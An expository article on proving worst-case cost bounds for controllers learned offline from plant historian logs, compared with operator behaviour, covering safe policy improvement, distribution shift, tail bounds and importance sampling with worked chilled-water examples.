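# Worst-Case Cost Bounds for Learned Controllers Relative to Logged Operator Behaviour

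## Learning a controller from plant records

An industrial plant such as a refinery, a paper mill or the cooling system of a large building records its own operation continuously, often for years. A computer can use those records to fit a new controller, a rule that turns the plant's measurements into actions such as opening a valve. A worst-case cost bound relative to logged behaviour is a mathematical statement that the new controller's cost, once it is in charge, will exceed the cost of the people and older controllers whose decisions were recorded by at most a stated amount. Cost may stand for energy, spoiled product, lost hours or a weighted sum of them. Running such plants is the subject of process control, an old branch of engineering. The mathematics comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions in which each decision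 affects later ones.

### Loops, operators and the historian

A control loop consists of a sensor, a rule and something the rule can move. For example, if a loop has to hold a stream of water at a set-point of 7 °C and the sensor reads 7.5 °C, the controller computes an error of half a degree and opens a cooling valve a little further. The next reading shows the effect. The usual rule is a PI (proportional-integral) controller, which adds a multiple of the present error to a multiple of the error accumulated so far. Because of the accumulated term, the valve keeps moving until even a small, persistent error is gone. Adding a third term for the error's rate of change makes it a PID controller. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reports that PID controllers dominate this bottom layer of automation,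 although their performance depends on how well they are tuned.

In steady operation, a rule-based controller often chooses the set-points and decides which machines run. It follows rules written by engineers, such as starting the second chiller when the load passes 720 kW. The rest is up to the operator, the person in the control room who watches the measurements, moves set-points and takes over by hand when the automatic rules no longer fit.

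Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, describe start-ups, shutdowns and grade changes (switches from one product specification to another) as still largely operator-driven, even in plants that automate their routine running. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, explain why. Software can step through a written start-up procedure, but the procedure does not capture the complex trajectory of a good start-up. Model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a sequence of future actions on a mathematical model of the plant, can capture it, and polyethylene plants that use it report grade changes 25–50% faster. But the model must stay accurate across the whole operating range, and building it takes a great deal of plant-specific work. Plants therefore still rely on the skill of experienced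 operators, many of whom are retiring.

People also still handle faults in automated plants, though perhaps not for long. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) gave a general-purpose AI model the information an operator would have and let it act on a benchmark process through a restricted interface. The model kept the process within all hard constraints in all 39 abnormal situations and operating-point changes, while basic regulatory control failed in 15 of them.

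While the plant runs, a database called the process historian stores time-stamped measurements, set-points, valve positions and alarms. For learning, these records are reduced to rows, each giving the condition of the plant at one moment, what the operator or controller did, the cost of that step and the condition that followed.

### A chilled-water plant as a decision problem

A chilled-water plant is a good running example because its purpose is simple. Cold water circulates through a building, absorbs heat from the air and returns warmer. Machines called chillers cool it again and pass the heat to a second water loop, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked on two such plants in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Like most chilled-water plants, both ran on a rule-based controller, which the trade calls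 the sequence of operations.

One of the decisions is the temperature set-point of the chilled water. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, simulated a plant in which it could change hourly between 5.5 and 11 °C. Raising it by 1 K makes the chiller roughly 3% more efficient. But warmer water carries away less heat per litre, so the pump must move more of it. Pump power rises with about the cube of the flow, so 20% more flow takes 73% more power. Above about 8 °C, the pump in their plant reached full speed, the supply air could no longer stay cool enough, and the fans used up the energy saved. The best set-point fell as the building's load rose, from roughly 7.75 °C while the load stayed under 250 kW to only about 5.6 °C once it passed 400 kW.

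The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has the following parts.

- The state s: what the controller knows about the plant at one moment. Luo and colleagues used 50 measurements, among them temperatures, flows and which machines were running.
- The action a: what the controller can set. Theirs had 12 components, some of them set-points and some on/off switches.
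- The transition probabilities: how likely each next state is, given the present state and action.
- The cost c(s, a) of one step. Luo and colleagues counted the energy used in five minutes.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real measurements satisfy it only roughly, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge about their own. For example, a PI controller's accumulated error affects what the controller does next, so it belongs in the state whether or not the historian stores it.

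A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. The learned controller is a policy, written π. So is the way the plant ran before: the behaviour policy β, whatever mixture of operators, PI loops and rules chose the actions in the logs. Nobody needs to be able to write β down, and usually nobody can. One complete run under a policy, such as a start-up or a day of cooling, is an episode, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon H. The expected cost of a policy is then

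J(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γ^(H−1) c_(H−1) ],

where c_t is the cost at step t and E denotes the average over everything random: weather, load, measurement noise. The discount factor γ shrinks each later cost a little. With γ = 1 every step counts equally, which works for short episodes. A plant that runs indefinitely needs γ below 1 to keep the sum finite, and 1/(1 − γ) then acts as an effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps that is 100 steps, a little over eight hours.

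The theory uses two further quantities. The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s onwards if π makes all the decisions. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted cost if the first action is a and π makes all later decisions. With γ = 0.99, a plant that uses 20 kWh in every step has a value of 20/(1 − 0.99) = 2,000 kWh. If Q^β(s, a) for a slightly warmer set-point is 1,998 kWh, then choosing that set-point once and returning to the old practice saves 2 kWh, including later effects.

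### Fitting a controller without trials on the plant

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program acts, observes the cost, adjusts its estimates and tries again, thousands or millions of times. On a working plant, the early trials could ruin product or equipment. Training in a good simulator avoids that risk, but Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that good simulators are mostly unavailable for server rooms, because existing ones need delicate calibration and still differ too much from the real room.

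Offline reinforcement learning uses only the logs. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020) point out in *Model-Based Offline Planning* that many systems already record operator commands and the resulting states, so an algorithm can produce a controller from those records without interacting with the system. Some methods fit the action value Q directly and then, in each state, choose the action with the lowest predicted cost. Others, including theirs, fit a model of how the plant responds and use it to plan.

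A controller learned from plant records can work on real equipment. Zhan and colleagues ran theirs in a commercial data centre, in experiments totalling 2,000 hours, and cut the cooling system's energy use by 14–21% without violating safety or operating limits. Luo and colleagues cut energy use by 9% and 13% at their two sites, but their controller learned only partly from existing records, because they refitted it every day on new data that included its own experiments.

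### Why the lowest predicted cost misleads

The obvious method, fitting Q as accurately as possible and always taking the action with the smallest value, fails for a reason largely unrelated to how well Q fits the logs.

Suppose a controller chooses among ten set-points to minimise energy use. The operators used one of them thousands of times, so the records show accurately that it uses 100 kWh. They used the other nine only occasionally. Each of those actually uses 105 kWh, but the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 kWh. Each estimate is unbiased, but the lowest of the nine will average about 90 kWh, and in 96 cases out of 100 at least one will be below 100. The controller will therefore nearly always replace the familiar set-point with a worse one, for which the predicted energy use is about 90 kWh and the actual use is 105. Choosing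 the lowest estimate favours set-points whose energy use has been underestimated, and the errors are largest for the set-points the operators seldom used.

Extrapolation makes matters worse because errors outside the logged range may not be random. For example, logs taken at low load from the plant of Zhao and colleagues might cover only set-points between 6 and 7.5 °C. Within that range, warmer water does save energy. A smooth curve fitted to those points would extend the trend to 11 °C and predict roughly another 10% off the chiller's consumption. Nothing in the logs would contradict this prediction, even though the real pump reaches its maximum speed at 8 °C.

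Many algorithms then compound the error. They compute Q from its own later values, through the relation

Q(s, a) = expected value of c(s, a) + γ · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over every action possible there, logged or not. The minimum imports the most flattering mistake at s′ into the estimate at s, and from there into the estimate for the state before. If each minimum understates the cost by 1 kWh, the total understatement settles at γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 kWh at γ = 0.99. In a trial on the plant the error would correct itself, because the controller would try the promising action and the meter would refute the promise. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold identify this missing contradiction as what separates offline learning from the ordinary kind.

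Fitting Q directly to the total costs in the logs keeps errors from compounding, but the controller can still select actions because Q underestimates their costs. Chan and colleagues used this method for simulated reactor start-ups, with logs from PI controllers. A version that used only its best estimates failed in 13 of 15 runs.

Errors in single decisions also affect later ones, because each action changes the plant's next state. A set-point that is slightly too warm leaves the building slightly too warm, and by afternoon the plant has reached a combination of load, temperature and pump speed that the operators never allowed. The controller's estimates are even less accurate there, so its next action is more unusual and moves the plant further from logged conditions. This mismatch between the states and actions in the logs and those the learned controller would produce is called distribution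 shift. It can build up quickly. If each five-minute decision had only a 1% chance of taking the plant outside logged conditions, the plant would stay within them all day on only about one day in eighteen (0.99²⁸⁸ ≈ 5.5%).

Plant logs are especially prone to this because good operation is repetitive. Their coverage, the extent to which they contain what the learned controller would encounter, is narrow by design. Luo and colleagues met an extreme case. Their rule-based controller was deterministic and had held many actions constant throughout the record, and the fitted model often predicted energy use from the state alone. Its error on the logs was small, but it was useless for choosing actions. They caught the fault by changing inputs artificially, for instance moving a chiller set-point by half a degree Fahrenheit, and checking whether the predicted energy changed as an engineer would expect.

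### Past operation as the yardstick

A learned controller that does well in simulation may be worse than the one it replaces, and the plant's owner would like to know before switching. Even careful simulation does not settle the question. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), a learned controller reached 72.1% energy efficiency over 90 simulated days, against 69.7% for the rule-based one. On the real system, the learned controller reached 72.4% and the rule-based one 74.7%. The real trial lasted only three days, so the exact gap deserves little weight, but the learned controller's advantage did not carry over even though the simulation had been calibrated.

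What an owner can hope for is a proof, worked out from the logs and some stated assumptions, that

J(π) ≤ J(β) + ζ.

The slack ζ is the extra cost over past operation that the proof allows. Guarantees of this form can differ, for example in whether they apply to an average or to every run.

A learned controller is compared with past practice because nobody knows what the best possible controller would cost. Zhao and colleagues note that the optimum is seldom known in studies of building control. They could approximate it only because their plants were small simulations in which they could try every action each hour or plan with perfect knowledge of the weather. Their results show that the gap between a good rule and the optimum is hard to guess in advance. In their two plants without storage, a well-chosen rule came within 0.2–1.3% of the near-optimal reference. When they added a tank for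 storing chilled water, the best rule cost 3,492 Australian dollars a week, compared with 3,077 for the perfect-foresight schedule.

The logs, by contrast, already record the plant operating under β, so averaging the cost of logged episodes estimates J(β) without a model. If 100 comparable and independent weeks averaged 5,600 kWh with a standard deviation of 560 kWh, the standard error would be 56 kWh, or 1%. The learned controller has never run, so it has no such average, and nearly all the mathematical difficulty is on the left-hand side of the inequality.

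Past operation is also known to be tolerable, in the sense that the owner has lived with it. Engineers already rely on this. In the chiller trials of Luo and colleagues, the learned controller only recommended set-points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that control went back to the sequence of operations whenever no available action was safe.

Logged behaviour can still be a poor baseline. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) reports 66.49 MWh for its learned controller against 92.35 MWh for the rules in use, a saving of 28%. Zhao and colleagues found much smaller margins over a good rule, so the size of this saving probably reflects weak rules as much as a good controller, and a guarantee of doing no worse than those rules would have meant little. β is also an average over everyone who produced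 the logs, so matching it does not mean matching the best operator on the shift. It also does not reflect improvements made after the logs were recorded. Luo and colleagues' partners retuned the sequence of operations before the trials began, which made it a stronger baseline than the average plant's rules. A bound computed from older logs would have compared the learned controller with the untuned version.

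## What "worst case" and "no worse than the operator" can mean

The claim that a learned controller is no worse than the operator, even in the worst case, is ambiguous. The worst case may be taken over the logs that chance could have produced, the plants that would fit those logs, or the days on which the controller will run. The operator's cost can also mean more than one thing. The claim can therefore be any of four kinds of statement, and a controller can satisfy one and badly fail another.

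- An expected-cost bound: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, J(π) ≤ J(β) + ζ.
- An uncertainty-set bound: for every plant model M in a set of models that the logs do not rule out, J_M(π) ≤ J_M(β) + ζ, where J_M is the expected cost if M is the true plant.
- A per-episode bound: in every episode, whatever disturbances occur, the learned controller costs at most (1 + λ) times what a reference controller would have cost in the same episode, plus a constant.
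- A tail bound: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes under π is at most the same average under β, plus ζ.

### The chance that the proof is wrong

Researchers use the term "safe policy improvement" for the search for a controller with an expected-cost bound. Despite the name, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the new controller need not be an improvement, because the bound allows some slack, ζ. The bound would prove a saving only if ζ were negative.

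Logs are a random sample of what the operators might have met, so an unlucky sample can make a poor controller look good. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call an algorithm safe if its failure probability, the chance that it returns a controller worse than a level chosen by the user, is at most δ. The algorithm may also return no controller. Suppose engineers run such an algorithm with δ = 0.05 at 100 plants, and every candidate controller is worse than the operators. On average, up to five candidates will pass, all of them wrongly, so δ = 0.05 does not mean that 95% of approved controllers are good.

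*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) starts from a criterion that treats the true plant as a draw from a probability distribution. That distribution is updated on the logs, and the inequality must hold with probability 1 − δ under the updated distribution. This gives a probability for one controller on one plant, but the probability depends on the starting distribution, which someone has to choose.

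### Two controllers, one unknown plant

An uncertainty-set bound replaces the unknown plant with a set of candidates and requires the inequality to hold for all of them. If the set contains the true plant with probability 1 − δ, the expected-cost bound holds with at least that probability. Both controllers must be evaluated on the same candidate.

Suppose the logs leave it unclear whether a chiller's condenser tubes are clean or fouled. With clean tubes, running the chiller costs 100 a day under the operators and 95 under the learned controller. With fouled tubes, it costs 120 and 114. The controller therefore saves at least 5 a day in either case. A cruder test compares the controller's highest possible cost, 114, with the operators' lowest, 100, and rejects the controller. The same test would reject the operators' own policy, because its highest cost, 120, exceeds its lowest, 100. Petrik,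 Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) raised this objection to the then-standard test in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*.

They also found that the best guarantee may require a controller that acts at random. For example, one action might save 1 unit if the tubes are clean and nothing if they are fouled, while another does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any saving, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected saving of ½ unit in both cases. The controller can still pick the useless action on a particular day. The worst case here is the worst plant, and the cost on each plant is still an average.

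### One bad shift in two hundred

Averages can hide a great deal. Say the operator costs 100 in every shift, and the learned controller costs 90 in 199 shifts out of 200 and 1,000 in the remaining one. Its mean cost is

(199 × 90 + 1,000) / 200 = 94.55,

so it satisfies an expected-cost bound with ζ = 0 and 5.45 to spare. A per-episode bound with no added constant requires 1,000 ≤ (1 + λ) × 100, which fails for every λ below 9. With λ = 0.1 the constant would have to be 890.

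Testing might well miss the expensive shift. If such shifts occur independently with probability 1 in 200, a trial of 200 shifts has a 37% chance of containing none. Engineers would need about 600 shifts in a row without one to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 200.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, give the per-episode bound a strict form. For every step h of every episode,

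C_h(π) ≤ (1 + λ) C_h(π†) + hb,

where C_h is the cost accumulated up to step h, π† is the reference, and λ and b are allowances fixed in advance. The bound has to hold at each step along the way as well as at the end, which rules out some sensible behaviour. A controller that fills a chilled-water tank early in the day might spend 14 in the first hour where the reference spends 10, and earn the difference back by evening. With λ = 0.1 and b = 0 the limit for that hour is 11. Setting b = 3 raises it to 14, but the extra allowance grows every hour. If the reference costs 240 over 24 hours, the limit for the whole day becomes 1.1 × 240 + 72 = 336, which is 40% above the reference.

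The reference in such a bound is a control prior, a trusted controller that a computer can evaluate at run time, such as the sequence of operations of a chilled-water plant. The behaviour policy usually can't serve as the reference, because nobody can compute what the operators would have done in the current conditions. A per-episode bound therefore applies relative to logged behaviour only to the extent that the prior resembles it. If the prior costs 110 where the operators cost 100, a λ of 0.1 allows the learned controller to cost up to 121.

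The prior's cost in the current episode is never observed, because the plant runs only once, under the learned controller. Yang and colleagues address this by using known limits on how much a change of action can affect costs and later states, and by keeping each action close to the prior's. They note that nobody can guarantee these constraints without some such knowledge of the system. Logs alone, however long, therefore cannot provide a per-episode bound.

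Averaging a per-episode bound over all episodes gives a possibly loose bound on expected cost. If the prior's cost averages 100 and λ is 0.1, the learned controller's cost averages at most 110. The controller with one disastrous shift has a lower average cost than that. Neither kind of guarantee is therefore always stronger than the other, because the comparison depends on the allowance in each.

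It also matters which quantity the bound covers. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) guarantees that, for every instance and at every step, a pump controller's accumulated risk score is at most 1 + λ times that of a prior. The score combines the water level's distance from its nominal value with a penalty on pump load. The guarantee does not cover energy and carbon costs, which are the reason for using machine learning. The method is designed only to make those costs low on average.

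### Bounds on the tail

A tail bound lies between a bound on the average and a bound on every run. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst 1% of shifts. For the controller that costs 1,000 on one shift in 200 and 90 on the rest, half of the worst 1% costs 1,000 and half costs 90, so its CVaR is 545. The operator's is 100. A bound on the 99th percentile would favour the controller instead. Its 99th percentile is 90, lower than the operator's, because the 1,000-cost shifts occur less than once in a hundred.

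Logs can support such bounds in principle. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) gives a method that bounds the entire distribution of an untried policy's outcomes, and from it the mean, variance, every percentile and the CVaR simultaneously. One way to estimate a distribution is to estimate how often the cost would exceed a fixed threshold, say 500. That frequency is the average of a variable equal to 1 when a shift's cost exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, so methods for averages apply. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) treats its thresholds this way. But there is much less research on learning controllers with low tail costs from fixed logs than on learning controllers with low average costs. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) attributes this largely to distribution shift.

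The 1% in "1%-CVaR" can refer to different things, so it helps to check which one a paper uses. Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset, trained a policy on it and computed the policy's expected performance, then repeated this 100,000 times. Their 1%-CVaR is the average over the worst 1% of those runs, so it measures the risk of getting an unlucky dataset. If every dataset had led to the controller with one disastrous shift, the 1%-CVaR would have been 94.55, which looks safe because expected performance averages that shift with all the others.

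A true tail bound also does not compare the two controllers day by day. Suppose the operators cost 1,000 on one very hot day and 100 on every other day, while the learned controller costs 1,000 on one mild day and 100 on every other day, including the hot one. Their costs have the same mean, percentiles and CVaR, but on the mild day the learned controller costs ten times as much as the operators.

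### Which operator, and which cost

The average cost in the log can differ from J(β), the operators' expected cost. In the earlier example of 100 weeks, with an average of 5,600 kWh and a standard error of 56, the true figure might well be 5,500. A controller with an expected cost of 5,590 would then be better than the logged average but worse than the operators. The controller should therefore be compared with a lower confidence limit on J(β), which at 95% is about 5,508 kWh. If the estimates for the controller and the operators each have a 5% chance of failing, the comparison has up to a 10% chance of failing.

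Thomas and colleagues avoid estimating J(β) by letting the user supply the number to beat, so their guarantee is relative to the operator only if that number reflects the operator's performance. Laroche and colleagues assume access to the baseline policy, which they consider more natural. That is probably true for a policy written in software, but a human operator's average cost is easier to obtain than their decision rule.

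A learned controller can beat the operators' average and still do worse than the best operator. Suppose three operators work equally many shifts and have average costs of 90, 100 and 110, so J(β) = 100. A controller with an average cost of 98 beats this mixture, but the shifts it takes over from the best operator cost 8 more on average. If the historian records who was on duty, an engineer could use the best operator's shifts as the reference, but that leaves only a third of the data for estimating the reference cost. The operator with the lowest logged average may also have been partly lucky, by the same selection effect that favours underestimated set-points.

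### Actions that nobody ever took

Everything so far assumes that the logs contain information about the actions the learned controller would take, but for some actions they contain none. If the operators never let the chilled water go above 7.5 °C, another ten years of logs from the same practice would contain no information about 9 °C. Statisticians call a quantity partly identified when even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range.

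Suppose that costs per episode lie between 0 and 1 and that the operators average 0.30. The learned controller averages 0.20 in episodes where it takes only logged actions, and in 10% of episodes it takes an unlogged one. Its expected cost then lies somewhere between

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.18 and 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.

Even the upper end is below 0.30, so the controller is better than the operators whatever the unlogged actions would have led to. If the share of such episodes is 15%, the range is 0.17 to 0.32, and the controller could be better or worse than the operators. The controller is certain to be better only when the share is below 12.5%.

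In *The Certification Exponent*, Wang (2026) calls a certification rule sound if it approves π with probability at most δ on every plant where π is no better than β. Wang proved that when some actions are missing from the logs, a sound rule can succeed if and only if π beats β even when every unlogged action is assigned the worst outcome.

1. Take the true plant and construct a twin that responds identically to every logged action but turns every unlogged action into the worst possible cost.
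2. The operators never took those actions, so the two plants produce any given log with equal probability.
3. If π does not beat β on the twin, a sound rule approves it there with probability at most δ.
4. The rule has only the logs to go on, so it approves π on the true plant with the same probability, even if π is far better there.

Conversely, a controller that beats the operator on the twin also does so on every plant consistent with the logs, and enough episodes will confirm this. The number needed depends on a quantity Wang calls the certification exponent. Wang traces the worst-case reasoning to bounds that Charles Manski published in 1990. The new result shows that no cleverer use of the logs can avoid that reasoning.

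Of 40 random test problems with unlogged actions, 26 were impossible to certify, although the new policy was actually better in 18 of those 26. Long episodes make certification harder because Wang's bound limits only the total cost, so it assigns the maximum cost to any episode with an unlogged action. If each of the 288 five-minute decisions in a day has a 0.1% chance of being unlogged, 25% of days contain at least one, and the worst-case cost in the example rises to 0.40. To keep that cost below 0.30, the controller could take an unlogged action only about once in 2,160 decisions.

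Wang assumes that the logging policy is known and that the probability of each action is recorded, which is seldom true of plant logs. The impossibility result still holds without this information, since a rule with less information can do no better, but it is less certain that enough episodes will suffice when people chose the actions.

### Ways to narrow the range

An engineer who cannot certify a controller might change it to take the operators' action wherever its own choice is unlogged. If that action costs 0.30, the average cost in the example with 15% unlogged cases is 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.215. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) studies this kind of fallback for single decisions. It works less well on a plant, because the controller's earlier actions may have led to a state in which no operator ever acted.

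That work also shows that comparing two policies can be easier than estimating either one. Suppose the engineers have retuned the old rules since the logs were made, and both the retuned rules and the learned controller would start a second chiller at a load where nobody used to. The cost of starting it is unknown, but for a single decision it is the same under both policies, so it cancels in the comparison. Ordinary sampling error remains even after the ambiguity about unlogged actions is removed. In 15 runs on public data, the cautious version of the method never certified an upgrade.

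Another way is to assume a limit on how fast the plant's cost changes with the set-point. If cost can change by at most 0.3 per kelvin, a set-point 1 K beyond a logged one that costs 0.20 can cost no more than 0.50. The 15% example then has a worst case of 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.245 and can be certified. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) proves that a policy chosen on such assumptions never does worse than the baseline, provided the assumptions are true and enough is known about the logged actions. The policy may still be far worse than the best one. An assumption based on cooler water could also fail at about 8 °C, where Zhao and colleagues' pump reached its maximum speed.

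The worst case also depends on what a decision-maker wants to avoid. Suppose a familiar set-point costs 0.30 and an unlogged one could cost anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) distinguishes three criteria. A pessimist compares the highest possible costs and keeps the familiar set-point, while an optimist compares the lowest and switches. Minimax regret minimises the largest possible loss relative to whichever choice turns out best. Staying could cost up to 0.25 more than switching, and switching could cost up to 0.15 more than staying, so minimax regret also favours switching. Although it is a worst-case rule, it does not guarantee doing as well as the operator.

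*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that a rule that maximises the guaranteed gain over the baseline instead keeps the baseline decision wherever the range of possible differences includes zero. Here the difference ranges from a saving of 0.25 to a loss of 0.15, so the rule leaves the set-point unchanged.

### A worst-case cost for any set of logs

Most theory of offline learning assumes that some optimal policy stays within the logged states and actions, which avoids the need to consider unlogged actions. Miyaguchi (2024), in *Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support*, drops this assumption and optimises a different quantity, J̃(π). Stated in terms of cost, J̃(π) is the highest expected cost of π on any plant that would generate the same distribution of data as the true plant. If the logs were unlimited, an uncertainty set would shrink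 to the set of these plants.

J̃(π) equals the cost of π on an altered plant. If π takes a step outside the logged states and actions, this plant enters a state it never leaves, and that step and every later one have the maximum cost. Earlier steps keep their actual costs. With costs per step between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and J scaled to the same range, a controller that costs 0.20 per step for 50 steps and then takes an unlogged action scores 0.395 × 0.20 + 0.605 × 1 = 0.68.

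For a controller that stays within the logs J̃ equals the true expected cost, and for any other it is an upper bound. This is enough for a comparison with the operators. Suppose the logs cover every state that β reaches, so that J̃(β) = J(β), and Miyaguchi's algorithm finds a controller within ε of the lowest achievable J̃, written J̃*. Then

J(π) ≤ J̃(π) ≤ J̃* + ε ≤ J̃(β) + ε = J(β) + ε,

which is an expected-cost bound with slack ε. The number of data rows needed grows as 1/ε², the usual statistical rate, so halving the slack takes four times as many.

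The drawback is that the method never credits an unlogged action with any benefit. Miyaguchi proves that a controller that takes only logged actions can always achieve the lowest J̃, so trying warmer water than the operators did cannot lower that minimum, however much it would save in practice. The guarantee also applies only to an average, so a controller with one disastrous shift in 200 could satisfy it. The method doesn't assume coverage, but it still relies on other assumptions. The fitted functions must be able to represent the relevant costs and policies, the theory covers only finitely many states and actions, and the rows of data must be independent draws, which successive five-minute readings from one plant are not.

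## Bounds from reweighting the logs

The learned controller has never run, but some logged episodes may have gone exactly as they would have under its control. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, estimates the controller's expected cost by giving those episodes more weight and the others less. It needs no model of the plant, but it works less well for longer runs because matching episodes become rare.

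### The identity for a whole episode

The probability of an episode is a product. The plant contributes the probability of the first state and of each later state, and the operators contribute β(a_t | s_t), the probability of the action they took. Under the learned controller the plant's factors stay the same and only the action factors change. Dividing one product by the other therefore cancels everything unknown about the plant and leaves the importance weight

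W = [π(a₀ | s₀) / β(a₀ | s₀)] × … × [π(a_(H−1) | s_(H−1)) / β(a_(H−1) | s_(H−1))].

If C is the total cost of the episode, then averaging W·C over the logs gives the controller's expected cost:

E_β[W·C] = Σ P_β(episode) · [P_π(episode) / P_β(episode)] · C = Σ P_π(episode) · C = J(π).

Suppose each episode contains one decision, whether to start a second chiller early. The operators do so half the time. An early start has cost 0.2 and a late one has cost 0.4, so J(β) = 0.3. The learned controller always starts the chiller early. Episodes with an early start therefore get weight 1/0.5 = 2, and the others get weight 0. The weighted average cost is ½ × 2 × 0.2 + ½ × 0 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is the controller's true cost.

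Subtracting the unweighted cost gives the comparison with the operators directly. The quantity D = (W − 1)·C has the average J(π) − J(β), so an upper confidence limit on the average of D is an expected-cost bound, and the limit itself is the slack ζ. In the chiller example D is 0.2 after an early start and −0.4 after a late one, which averages to −0.1. The limit is valid under these premises:

- The engineer knows the probability that β gave to each logged action. Estimating these probabilities from operators' records is a separate problem.
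- β gives a positive probability to every action that π might take. If it does not, some of the controller's episodes are missing from the sum, and the average of W·C understates its cost.
- Episodes are independent, and the plant and its conditions stay the same after the switch.
- The total cost lies between known limits, here 0 and 1.
- Nobody used the episodes in the average to choose π.

### Ten decisions and a weight of 1,024

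Now suppose an episode has ten decisions, and at each one the operators choose the controller's action with probability 0.5. Only 1 logged episode in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches the controller at all ten. That episode has weight 1,024, and every other episode has weight 0.

The simplest confidence limit is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values in a range of width b, with probability at least 1 − δ,

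true average ≤ sample average + b·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here D lies between −1 and 1,023, so b = 1,024. For a margin of 0.1 at δ = 0.05, the number of episodes must be

n = b² · ln(1/δ) / (2 × 0.1²) = 1,024² × 2.996 / 0.02 ≈ 157 million.

At one run a day, collecting that many runs would take 430,000 years. If the controller itself were running, b would be 1, and 150 runs would be enough to measure its cost with the same margin.

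Hoeffding's inequality allows for the possibility that extreme values are common, although only 1 episode in 1,024 has one. The empirical Bernstein inequality takes this into account by using the sample variance V. Its margin is

√(2V·ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

If costs average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, whether or not the episode matches, V is about 102 and the margin falls to 0.1 after roughly 216,000 episodes, about 730 times fewer. In the worst case, when every episode costs 1, it takes about 920,000. The logs must still accumulate enough matching episodes. The 216,000 episodes contain about 210 of them, not far from the 150 episodes that a direct trial would need.

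### Cutting off the largest weights

Both formulas still depend on b, the largest value that could occur. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) removes this dependence by clipping, which replaces every weighted score above a threshold c with c. The paper tests this on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, with 20 decisions per episode and rewards scaled so that higher is better. In 100,000 episodes, the weighted scores averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was above a billion. The quantity being bounded was known to lie between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, the empirical Bernstein inequality gave −129,703, and clipping with a threshold near 100 gave 0.154.

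Clipping large weighted rewards lowers their average, so a lower bound on the expected reward still holds. Clipping weighted costs would understate the cost and could make an upper bound on it false. Each cost C therefore has to be converted to a saving, 1 − C, before weighting. If L is then a lower bound on the controller's expected saving, J(π) ≤ 1 − L. With this conversion, the bound on J(π) also holds when actions are missing from the logs, because Thomas and colleagues prove that missing actions can only lower the estimated saving. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the clipping threshold must be chosen independently of the episodes used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the data for choosing it.

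Clipping works when very large weights are much rarer than moderately large ones. It would help little in the ten-decision example, where all matching episodes have the same weight, so clipping would shrink all the useful evidence equally.

In a second test, Thomas and colleagues used an advertising simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The new policy raised expected clicks per 20-step episode from about 0.0765 to 0.086, or 12%. Their method needed 2 million episodes to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was any improvement. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that many episodes in a week or two. A plant with one episode a day would take about 5,500 years to collect them.

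On smaller datasets, the method's bound may be too loose to be useful. In the experiments of *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), the method's lower bound stayed close to zero at every sample size, while the lower bound from a method that assumes costs change smoothly between similar states and actions reached 85% of the true value.

### One candidate and one test

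So far we have assumed that the controller was fixed in advance. In practice, a computer searches through many controllers, and the same logs might be used for both the search and the test. If two bad candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. With thousands of such candidates, at least one will almost certainly pass.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* avoids this with a held-out safety test. Thomas and colleagues proceed as follows.

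1. Put a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for a single candidate, favouring controllers that seem likely to pass the later test.
3. Compute the confidence bound for that candidate on the test set.
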